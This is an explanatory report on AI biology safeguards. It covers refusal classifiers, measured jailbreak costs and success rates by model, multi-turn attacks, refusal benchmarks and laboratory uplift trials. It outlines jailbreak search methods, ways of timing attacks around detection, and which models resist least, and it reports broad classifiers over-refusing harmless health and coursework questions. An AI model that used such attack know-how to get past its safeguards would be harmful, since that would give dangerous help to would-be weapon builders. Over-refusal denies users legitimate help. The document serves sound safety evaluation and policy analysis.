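About one flag in 10,500 is correct. Catching every dangerous message would improve that only to one in 10,000, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would improve it to about one in 1,050.

It also helps to have a second, slower classifier review all the flags. If it keeps 95% of the true ones and wrongly keeps 1% of the false ones, about 1,000 false alarms and nine true hits remain. That is one true hit in roughly 110 flags, which people could realistically investigate. This assumes that the two classifiers make mistakes independently.

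A single flag is therefore poor evidence against a user. It may justify withholding one answer, but a ban does more harm to an innocent person, so developers have good reason to wait for a pattern of suspicious requests before banning anyone. Fallback is also appealing if nearly everyone a classifier stops is innocent, because a slightly weaker answer is much better for them than no answer.

### Fable 5's biology classifier

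When Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, it used a classifier to block almost all biology questions and send them to Opus 4.8 instead. Earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions about bioweapons. Anthropic said it no longer trusted that approach because well-resourced groups might seek the model's help with very risky research, and because models had become better at real scientific tasks. The company knew the classifier would frustrate legitimate users, but said that waiting for a more precise one would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Across all subjects, fewer than 5% of sessions involved rerouting.

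Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) classes biology requests as clearly harmful, dual use, very probably harmless or clearly harmless. A classifier is meant to block the first two. As a safety margin, it also deliberately blocks some probably harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. A dangerous question disguised as ordinary research may get past a classifier without this margin but be caught by one that has it. At launch, the margin was so wide that the classifier blocked many everyday questions about health.

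Anthropic announced a narrower classifier on August 7. It had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new data. In Anthropic's tests, biology requests fell back to the weaker model about 85% less often. Users could now get Fable 5's help with laboratory results, symptoms and biology coursework, and health professionals could use it for more clinical tasks.

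Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked, and Opus 5 now answered them instead. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. These fields are hard to unblock because so much of the work is dual use. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, for example, scientists isolated the components of snake venom that make blood pressure collapse. Makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect people from.

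The 85% figure measures how much less often the classifier intervenes. The classifier could have become more accurate or merely more lenient, so the figure doesn't show whether security stayed the same. Anthropic said it had checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. It kept the same biology safeguards for the next model, according to the *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September. Both models also have separate classifiers for cybersecurity, which Anthropic described in more detail when it put Fable 5 back on sale after the recall.

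### OpenAI's and Google's safeguards

OpenAI also checks biology requests in two stages. According to its description, quoted by Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first decides whether the content "is related to biology". If it is, a second classifier that uses more compute examines it. Anthropic's second-generation system instead looks for signs of harm from the start.

Each design has a likely weakness. A filter that looks only for biology doesn't judge the user's intentions, so lying about their purpose shouldn't help a user get past it. However, it also sends harmless requests, such as biology homework, to the expensive classifier, and it could miss a request disguised as another subject. Fable 5's launch classifier was similarly broad, but it sent almost everything it flagged directly to the weaker model.

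The Frontier Model Forum's July 2025 survey gives a general picture of Google's approach. It found that all member firms' safety frameworks mentioned refusal training and automated monitoring of requests and answers. Only some also mentioned specially trained classifiers, checks for suspicious patterns of use, and releasing a model to a small group first. The leading developers therefore rely on much the same basic layers. The survey does not identify which combination works best, and the frameworks describe companies' plans, not how well their safeguards resist attack.

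### Would a serious attacker care about the delay?

One objection to the best published results is that fifty hours is little more than a working week, while a biological weapons project could take months. If a capable group can find a universal jailbreak in fifty hours, the safeguards barely slow the project down.

According to Anthropic's ASL-3 report, the most likely danger is a publicly available jailbreak. Before classifiers, almost anyone could find one online that worked on most forbidden questions. The company expects attackers to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it tries to keep any such jailbreak from staying available for long. It predicted that highly effective public jailbreaks would exist on no more than one day in every five to ten. Attackers who looked for their own would have to find one well before bounty hunters and other testers discovered the same weakness,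 which Anthropic considers unlikely.

Attackers face other obstacles besides the hours a search takes. Monitoring may detect the account during the search, and a jailbreak that works may make the model's answers worse. A real attacker also has no automatic grader, and may have to try an answer in a laboratory to learn whether it is correct. Sharma and colleagues illustrate the cumulative effect with a simple model in which an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step. The chance of getting one at all ten steps of a project would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. This assumes that the steps are independent, but a universal jailbreak that works at one step will probably work at the next.

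The reply is convincing about novices who depend on jailbreaks that other people publish. It is less convincing about a skilled group that keeps its own jailbreak secret, because Anthropic can't fix a technique it hasn't noticed. Even if the prediction about public jailbreaks is right, one day in every five to ten is 9 to 18 days in a 90-day project, and a patient attacker could save up questions for those days. Anthropic admits that its protection is weaker against threats that need only a little help.

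By the time Fable 5 launched, the company was citing well-resourced attackers as a reason for much broader blocking. It also said that it probably couldn't prevent every universal jailbreak, and that it aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone used them at scale. So a fifty-hour delay helps against a determined group mainly if monitoring finds the group in that time.

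## How hard is it to jailbreak today's models?

The difficulty depends mainly on which model the attacker chooses. In July 2026, outside testers found reusable jailbreaks for two leading models at an estimated cost of under $300 each, while two other models resisted every attempt in the same test. The safeguards on several recent open-weight models have failed almost completely. Even the models that resisted may still be vulnerable, since experts with more time and better tools have got past similar safeguards.

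### The cost of finding a universal jailbreak

FAR.AI, a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, ran the July test. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tried the same attacks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They started with 67 building blocks, mostly adapted from public jailbreaks, which could be combined in more than 100 million ways. Software picked 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester put together another 500.

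The team then wrote 360 harmful requests to try them on, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half were technical questions with no plausible innocent use, and half openly stated a harmful aim. The team first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If it worked on at least half of them, the team tried it on 24 new ones, and if it passed again, on all 72. The team called a jailbreak universal if it worked on at least 54 of a domain's 72 requests (75%).

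| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | Over $14,000 |

More than three quarters of the expert's combinations worked on Grok 4.5 in at least one domain. Skill made far less difference against the two strongest models, where the expert also found no combination that worked.

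The dollar figures assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attacker would pay. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound. If none of 1,000 random combinations works, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or it could be zero. An attacker might have to spend much more than $14,000, or might never find a universal jailbreak this way.

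In FAR.AI's technical results, finding a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that was universal in at least one domain cost $58 on average. The cheapest domain was cyber, at $24. In biology, the expert found ten universal jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes the $58 attack more broadly, as one that worked in every domain.

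That zero is less reassuring than it looks, because the automatic graders often missed successful biology jailbreaks. When FAR.AI's staff checked 600 answers by hand, the graders had missed about 24% of the real successes overall and 33% of those in biology. If the graders missed a third of every jailbreak's successes, a jailbreak that always worked would score only 67%, below the 75% threshold. The errors can't be that uniform, since ten combinations passed on Grok 4.3, but the test may well have overlooked some biology jailbreaks.

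Timm and colleagues left out of their test attacks that adapt to the model's responses, which they describe as costly but particularly effective against the most robust models. The results therefore give strong evidence that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were weak against jailbreaks, but much less evidence about how Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would fare against a determined specialist. The team also tested the models only in chat, although models often refuse less when they act as agents.

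Fable 5's result is also specific to July, before Anthropic narrowed its biology classifier. Both Anthropic and OpenAI have released newer models since.

### A minimum standard

FAR.AI used the same attacks to define a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily found version of these jailbreaks reliably produces usable help with cyberattacks or weapons that could cause mass casualties. The standard requires only defences that several developers already use and have described publicly.

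A model that fails therefore has weaknesses its developer could have fixed with known methods, though even one that passes could still be vulnerable to other attacks. Timm and colleagues attribute the best results to more than a year of work on layered safeguards, which Anthropic introduced in May 2025 and OpenAI in July 2025.

### Hours of expert work

The UK's AISI measures how long its own experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about the institute's work, Davies reported that this time had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. Attack methods also improved during that period, so the increase may understate how much the defences improved.

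The institute nevertheless broke every system it tested. The talk was given soon after GPT-5's release in August 2025, so it doesn't cover the models in FAR.AI's test. Still, the newer safeguards have not ended jailbreaking. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that researchers "consistently find techniques" for getting around developers' safeguards. Gleave runs FAR.AI, whose toolkit had just failed against two models.

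Davies also compared models' resistance to jailbreaks with their scores on general ability tests. Ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). This supports Wei and colleagues' earlier conclusion that more capable models aren't automatically safer.

The time it takes to find a jailbreak is easier to interpret than a dollar estimate based on a particular toolkit, but it depends on who is doing the work. AISI's testers specialise in jailbreaks and have worked with most of the leading developers. A novice might never manage a jailbreak that takes these testers seven hours, unless someone publishes it.

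### What models answer without a jailbreak

Some models answer dangerous questions when a user simply asks. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, built a test to measure this. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes the test's 542 biology questions, written by 15 experts with PhDs. Models should refuse to answer 398 for ordinary users. Of these, 249 concern the most dangerous knowledge and 149 concern dual-use research that vetted scientists might need. The other 144 are harmless questions that models should answer, including some on subjects close to the dangerous ones.

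The researchers asked each of 52 models from ten developers every question ten times. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the questions it should have refused, while DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight Chinese model, refused 5.6%. Most of OpenAI's full-size GPT-5 models refused between 65% and 75%. A developer's smaller or older models could refuse far less often than its best ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, refused 41.1%.

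The strictest models also refused more of the harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% of them, whereas most models answered more than 98%. The harmless questions it refused were mostly about subjects close to the dangerous ones, not ordinary biology. A stricter policy doesn't always have this effect. Between May and July, Google raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on dangerous questions from 45.5% to 73.5% with almost no change in its answers to harmless ones.

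A model with a high overall score can still do little to stop a user who wants help with a particular subject. A single subject, which the researchers kept anonymous for safety, accounted for 42% to 45% of the dangerous questions that the four best models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every question on it.

### The gap between open and closed models

No open-weight model came close to the strictest closed ones on BioTIER. The best, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, refused 47.1% of the dangerous questions. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a refusal rate of 64.6% on the same part of the test for Beam, a newer open-weight model released in November. That narrows the gap considerably, but anyone who downloads Beam can still retrain it to stop refusing.

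A high refusal rate may also disappear as soon as someone uses a jailbreak. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 2026), published in November, describes tests of one of the latest Kimi models from Moonshot, a Chinese company. The model helped with only 0.3% of harmful requests when the researchers asked directly, but with up to 99.4% when they used a single reusable jailbreak. The technique worked in every domain they tested.

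FAR.AI had obtained similar results in May with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that attackers with little skill could get past the model's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time. A public jailbreak for the previous model still worked unchanged, so the developer had not fixed even a known weakness.

Kimi models have also failed other outside tests. Mindgard, a company that tests AI security, found in July that it could get Kimi K2.6 and K3 Swarm to explain how to make biological weapons and carry out assassinations. The BBC reported this in September, and Albanian Daily News reprinted the article as *Chinese AI tool Told Researchers How to Make Bioweapons* (2026). Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, said that once the jailbreak worked, the model would discuss any topic and suggest other harmful ones. Moonshot began an internal review and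 said it was discussing the findings with Mindgard.

Demonstrations like Mindgard's show that a jailbreak exists, but not how often it works or whether the resulting instructions are correct. The FAR.AI result for Kimi K3.1 Pro is stronger evidence about reliability because it includes a success rate. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British and US government institutes, found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from doing offensive cyber work.

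These weaknesses limit the protection that stricter models provide, because someone refused by one model can try another. Marshall and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 alone answered 379 of the 398 dangerous questions, and that combining six models raised the total only to 388. An attacker who will accept an answer of any quality therefore needs just one permissive model.

DeepSeek-V3.1 is an old model, and its answers may be less useful than those a stronger model could give if it didn't refuse. But open-weight models are catching up quickly. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* estimates that they are only about four months behind closed models in capability. On that estimate, strict safeguards on a leading closed model delay access to similar abilities by months, unless developers of open-weight models also find a way to protect theirs.

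### Conversations with several turns

BioTIER asks each question in a separate conversation, but a model that refuses once may still comply later in the same conversation. Cisco, a US networking and security company, compared single-message attacks with attacks over several turns on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. DIGIT reported that Cisco used the same software and sets of prompts for all of them. The test included 30,090 single-message attacks and 6,986 attacks over several turns, according to an article on longform.social. It covered many kinds of harmful request, not only biology.

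SiliconANGLE (2026) gave the following success rates for attackers:

| Model | One message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.1% | 7.9% |

Grok 4.1 Fast and Nova 2 Lite were equally vulnerable to single-message attacks, but when attacks ran over several turns, Grok had the worst score of all 15 models and Nova had the best. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* pointed out that all three Amazon models did better in the multi-turn test. For more than half of the models, the two scores differed by at least 15 percentage points.

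Cisco's researchers, quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, concluded that a single-message score "is not a reliable proxy" for what happens when an attacker can adapt. The Amazon results support that conclusion best. If every model had simply become weaker in longer conversations, the single-message test would still have ranked them correctly.

Constantin (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* that Cisco's researchers also got information about biological weapons from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The headline includes success rates of up to 88%, but that probably isn't a figure for biology, because it matches the Grok model's score in Cisco's general test and Grok was not one of the three chatbots named.

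### Why the measurements disagree

FAR.AI and SecureBio tested three of the same models within days of each other, around the start of July. Their results agreed for Claude Opus 4.8, which refused 95% of BioTIER's dangerous questions and for which FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak. GPT-5.5 refused only 52.3% of the questions, but FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for it. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 73.5%, but FAR.AI found hundreds of jailbreaks for it across the five domains.

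BioTIER mostly measures a developer's policy on which questions the model should answer, while FAR.AI's test measures how well the model's refusals withstand attacks. OpenAI seems to have allowed GPT-5.5 to answer many questions that SecureBio would block, while guarding quite well against jailbreaks on the narrower set it did block. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused more questions, but attackers could get around its refusals more easily.

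Results also depend on what counts as a successful jailbreak. On BioTIER, an answer counts against the model if it contains the substance of what the user asked for, even if it is incomplete or comes with warnings. FAR.AI requires specific, usable instructions, so the same answer could count as a safeguard failure on BioTIER but not in FAR.AI's test. A jailbreak that works on 50 of the 72 biology requests also isn't universal by FAR.AI's definition, although an attacker would find it very useful. Anthropic's public challenge in 2025 was stricter still, since participants had to get answers to all eight questions.

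Someone also has to judge the answers, and few people could read hundreds of thousands of them, so FAR.AI and SecureBio both used language models as graders. SecureBio's three graders agreed in about 96% of cases, but they could all be wrong in the same cases. FAR.AI's comparison with human judgements is more informative, though the people who made those judgements were experts in jailbreaks, not in weapons.

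Neither group checked whether the harmful information was correct. A jailbreak can make a model's answers worse, so a high success rate could overstate the danger. But Timm and colleagues cite newer research in which this loss of quality disappeared as models became more capable. They also argue that such a loss couldn't explain a difference as large as the one between Grok 4.5 and Fable 5.

Account bans would make some of these attacks much harder outside a test. Random search needed about 16 combinations on average to find a universal jailbreak for Grok 4.5, and FAR.AI tested each combination with 40 harmful requests, for a total of more than 600. If each request carried a 5% chance of a ban, an attacker copying this procedure would lose about 30 accounts. Using fewer requests per combination would reduce that number, and someone running an open-weight model on their own computer wouldn't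 need an account.

Scores can also change while the model's name stays the same. Between May and July, GPT-5.5's refusal rate on BioTIER fell by 15 percentage points and Grok 4.20's fell by 12, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose by 28. In May, none of Gemini's refusals came from Google's filters outside the model, but by July almost all of them did. Tests of a closed model therefore measure the whole service on a particular date, and two groups may get different results because they tested in different months.

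MLCommons, an industry group that develops standard tests for AI, proposed one way to separate a model's policy from its resistance to jailbreaks. Its method measures the model's safety with ordinary requests, repeats the test with well-known jailbreaks, and reports the difference. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the same calculation on FAR.AI's figures gives a drop of up to 99 percentage points. But a model that answers nearly everything without a jailbreak would have a very small drop, so comparing models also requires their starting scores.

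## How much would a jailbroken model help someone build a biological weapon?

How much a jailbroken model would help depends mainly on what the user already knows and which model they use. In the largest public laboratory trial, models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to how many novices completed a core set of tasks. Models have improved much since then, and Anthropic believes that its best ones, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced groups. Any attacker would still need materials, equipment and practice, which a jailbreak can't provide.

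### What a model can and cannot supply

A model can explain published science, draft a plan and suggest why an experiment went wrong. It can also combine knowledge from several fields, which might otherwise take several specialists. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) describes how specialised biological models are speeding up discovery, design and experiments. An agent could operate some of those tools for someone who doesn't know how.

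The physical work requires materials, equipment, somewhere to work and enough practice to carry out delicate procedures reliably. A model can give advice about all of these, but an attacker would still have to get suppliers to ship orders and develop the manual skill.

Novices have the most to learn, so a model could in principle help them most, but they are the least able to recognise a wrong answer. A trained biologist already has practical skills and perhaps a laboratory, and mainly lacks knowledge from outside their own field. A state programme can hire specialists and build its own facilities, so a model would mostly save it time.

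States also depend least on jailbreaks. Anthropic cites a 2026 assessment by the US intelligence agencies that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic sells only to vetted partners, has the same weights as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that a determined attempt by a sophisticated state, such as stealing the weights, could have a significant chance of obtaining Mythos 5's biological abilities without any safeguards.

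Researchers usually measure uplift by giving people a model with some or all of its safeguards switched off. This approximates a jailbreak that always works and doesn't reduce the quality of the answers. A real jailbreak may fail partway through a project or make the answers worse, so these trials probably overstate what the same person would gain by jailbreaking the same model.

### The largest laboratory trial

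In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether models help in a real laboratory. They randomly divided 153 novices into a group of 76 who could use the internet but no AI, and a group of 77 who could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques.

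The trial ran from June to August 2025 and consisted of 39 four-hour sessions. Active Site, a US non-profit, gave the participants a fully equipped laboratory, safety training and five tasks that modelled steps in producing a virus. It told them what to achieve but not how, and they had to choose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

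The models ran without safety classifiers. Since the tasks were ordinary laboratory work, refusals probably don't explain the results. At the start of the study, participants could use Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, among others. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before it ended.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). A difference this small could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

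However, so few people finished that the trial gives only a rough estimate of any effect. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without models and 40% with them. Given how few people succeeded, they calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence against a very large effect on novices in 2025, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

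### Signs of smaller benefits

The secondary results favoured the models slightly. The clearest difference was in a cell-growing task, which 68.8% of the group with models completed, compared with 55.3% of the other group (P = 0.059). Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. The group with models also succeeded about six days sooner on average.

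Hong and colleagues broke four of the tasks into 22 steps to measure partial progress. For 21 of those steps, a larger share of people reached the step in the group with models than in the group without. When the researchers pooled the results of all five tasks, they estimated that success on a typical task was 1.42 times as likely with models, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, which makes it weaker evidence than the main result.

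The models' errors and the participants' behaviour help explain why the benefit was small. In a DNA assembly task, the models often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner, but their requests were no more likely to be correct. About 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture to ask what had gone wrong, and those who used the models most did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. By the end, people with models thought the models had been less helpful than they had thought in the second week, while people without them had become more convinced that models would have helped.

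Most specialists had expected much more. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many novices would complete the core tasks. Thirty of the 77 were "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions.

| | Internet only | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Median prediction, virologists | 30% | 40% |
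| Median prediction, all 77 people | 12% | 27% |
| Median prediction, superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists were the least accurate, perhaps because people who have done this work for years forget how hard it is for a beginner. But the groups were small, so chance could partly explain how they ranked.

Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after the forecasters learned the trial's results. They said they would raise it to 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with models and 5% without. They therefore treated the trial as one of many factors in the risk of an outbreak.

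### What the trial leaves open

The trial doesn't measure how much today's models help. The models it tested are several generations out of date, and its participants had only four hours of training in using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate, especially for models connected to specialised tools or laboratory automation.

The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks and didn't require participants to combine them into a complete project. It was also harder in some ways, because participants worked alone for four hours a day, weren't allowed to study at home and had only eight weeks. A determined group could take much longer and divide the work among people with different skills.

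It is hard to run trials fast enough to keep up with new models. According to a post by one of the trial's authors for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new leading models came out while it was running. The post recommends running a trial about every six months to check whether the quicker written tests still predict what happens in a laboratory.

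After seeing the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected 7% of novices with access to models to succeed in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Those increases are modest, but Parry and colleagues point out that models have often improved on written tests faster than forecasters expected.

### Larger effects on a screen

Models help novices far more with written problems. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of biology questions and computer tasks. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with models as with the internet alone (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with the internet but no AI had completed four of the sets, and novices with models outscored them on three.

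The comparison with experts is less impressive than it sounds, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the novices had ample time, up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Only ten people took the written and multiple-choice tests, so those results depend heavily on how each person used the models.

The study also found that models working alone often scored higher than novices using them. A person who can't tell a good answer from a bad one may ignore correct advice or ask the wrong question. Nearly 90% of participants said they had little trouble getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards, so a novice may not need a jailbreak for questions like those in the study.

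AI models have also helped people in planning exercises. In Anthropic's weapons-planning trials, which gave participants up to two days, those with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored much higher than the internet-only group and produced plans with substantially fewer critical failures. A similar experiment by other researchers in 2023 found no significant difference, which suggests that later models are more useful for planning.

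However, Anthropic's groups were small, with 8 to 10 people each, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, looked for such trials at seven leading developers in July 2025 and found that only Anthropic had reported any.

Hong and colleagues suggest why AI models help people so much more in on-screen tests than in laboratory work. Experts write test questions in precise technical language, so the questions already contain the important details. A novice in a laboratory has to notice that something is wrong, work out which details matter and describe them to the model. The novice must then judge the answer and act on it. A model that scores well on expert-written questions may do much worse when a beginner leaves out important details.

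### Is hands-on skill a strong barrier?

Tacit knowledge is know-how that people usually learn by doing and find hard to put into words, such as recognising by eye when a reaction is ready. If building a biological weapon requires a lot of it, written advice can give a beginner only limited help.

In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge, or skill that is hard to put into words, as a barrier. Their paper, published by the US research organisation RAND, discusses a Norwegian extremist who made an explosive through complex chemical work, and scientists' earlier efforts to write down how to produce viruses. Brent and McKelvey conclude from these cases that people can put the most important elements of a technical project into words, so a language model can supply them.

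They then questioned three models from 2024 about producing a virus and judged the guidance accurate. They think models could already guide a motivated user towards a biological weapon, and they recommend replacing general knowledge tests with tests of how well a model helps with each element of a project.

Hong and colleagues' trial is evidence against the claim that this guidance is enough for a beginner. About 95% of novices with newer models failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, even with a stocked laboratory. Brent and McKelvey knew what to ask and could judge the answers, so their conversations show what information a model can give, but not whether a novice could obtain and use it. The explosives case is also limited evidence about biological weapons, because chemistry differs from work with living cells, which can die or become contaminated without an obvious sign.

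Yet the same trial suggests that hands-on skill is a weaker barrier for some tasks than experts had assumed. More than half of the internet-only group managed to grow cells, which was supposed to be difficult without a mentor. Anthropic had noticed something similar in a 2024 pilot with eight people, where both groups did surprisingly well and Claude gave no measurable benefit. Those procedures were fairly basic, and eight people are too few to establish much. Still, the participants' preference for YouTube suggests that videos can teach some skills that are hard to describe.

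Some of the novices' difficulties in the DNA task came from models giving wrong answers to questions that have correct written answers, rather than from a lack of hands-on skill. Such errors should become rarer as models improve, and Hong and colleagues note that newer biology-specific systems already make far fewer of them. Models could therefore become more useful in the laboratory even if the manual work stays as difficult as it is now.

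Developers also try to test tacit knowledge with written questions. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a set of questions that people without hands-on experience would find obscure. All the models OpenAI tested scored above 63%, which was the 80th percentile among experts with PhDs, but none beat the experts' consensus score of 80%. OpenAI's o3 scored highest. METR notes that o3 also outperformed 94% of virologists on Virology Capabilities Test questions in their own specialities. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, considers this test much more informative about biological risk than two broader ones, partly because it targets tacit knowledge.

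These scores are impressive, but in a written question, someone has already noticed that the experiment failed and described the symptoms. The scores are therefore better evidence that a model could advise an experienced scientist than that it could make up for a beginner's lack of experience.

### How much experts might gain

Trained biologists may get more from a jailbreak than novices, because they can ask precise questions and catch mistakes. METR's post says that expert teams need trials of their own, but that these will be much harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, and success in new research is harder to measure than success at an established procedure.

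Anthropic has run smaller exercises. In one, six PhD-level biologists had 16 hours to design a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Each was paired with an expert in using language models, and all six teams used Mythos 5. Three of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI.

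This suggests that a strong model can make up for a lack of specialist knowledge, at least on paper. But it is weak evidence of the effect's size, since there were only six teams and none worked without the model. Graders also estimated the time saved without watching anyone do the work unaided.

Anthropic also asked biological defence specialists to test how well the model could help with weapons. They found it particularly good at mastering the literature and connecting different fields, and several said its integrated design help was something "few people could provide on demand". The model was much weaker at generating original ideas and recovering from serious errors.

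In separate chemical tests, people with more scientific expertise got more out of the model. It presented figures with the same confidence whether it had found them in a source, estimated them or invented them. Users could tell the difference only by recalculating the figures, which a trained scientist can do but a novice often can't. Non-experts with the model still did significantly better than those with only the internet, although the model couldn't solve the practical problems of producing a weapon at scale.

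### How developers rate their own models

Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon that could cause catastrophic harm. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if a well-resourced team developing a new weapon could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists the team would otherwise have to recruit.

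In June 2026, Anthropic treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1, though it found it difficult to be fully confident. It judged that the model fell short of CB-2, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models". Anthropic thought Mythos 5 could probably speed up an expert team's work on a new weapon and materially improve the team's chances of success. It also suspected that the model might already be able to replace world-class experts in a few areas.

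Anthropic said in August that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor "significant uplift". This is consistent with that judgement, because a model can save an expert team months of work without replacing its most important specialist. Fable 5 has the same weights as Mythos 5, so a jailbreak that defeated all of Fable 5's biology safeguards would give the user roughly what Mythos 5 offers.

Anthropic also treats Claude Opus 5 as reaching CB-1, and its September system card puts Claude Opus 5.5 in the same category. Opus 5 has been Fable 5's fallback for biology since August, so even the fallback model needs strong safeguards.

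Most recently, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2, released in November, had not crossed the CB-2 threshold. Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 are again one model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from the system card. No expert team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. The model still showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as exaggerating how original a small change was.

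Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews new models, agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic hadn't said what result would cross the threshold. He also doubted that these exercises would reveal a sudden jump in ability before it happened. The first criticism is fair, because outsiders can't easily check a threshold that depends on expert judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, also records an update to the threshold for new weapons, so judgements from different periods may use different definitions.

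OpenAI rates its models' biological and chemical abilities under its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model is rated "High" if it could give meaningful help to novices with basic technical training in creating known biological or chemical threats. This threshold is close to Anthropic's CB-1. OpenAI first gave the rating to ChatGPT agent in July 2025 as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. It later gave GPT-5 the same rating.

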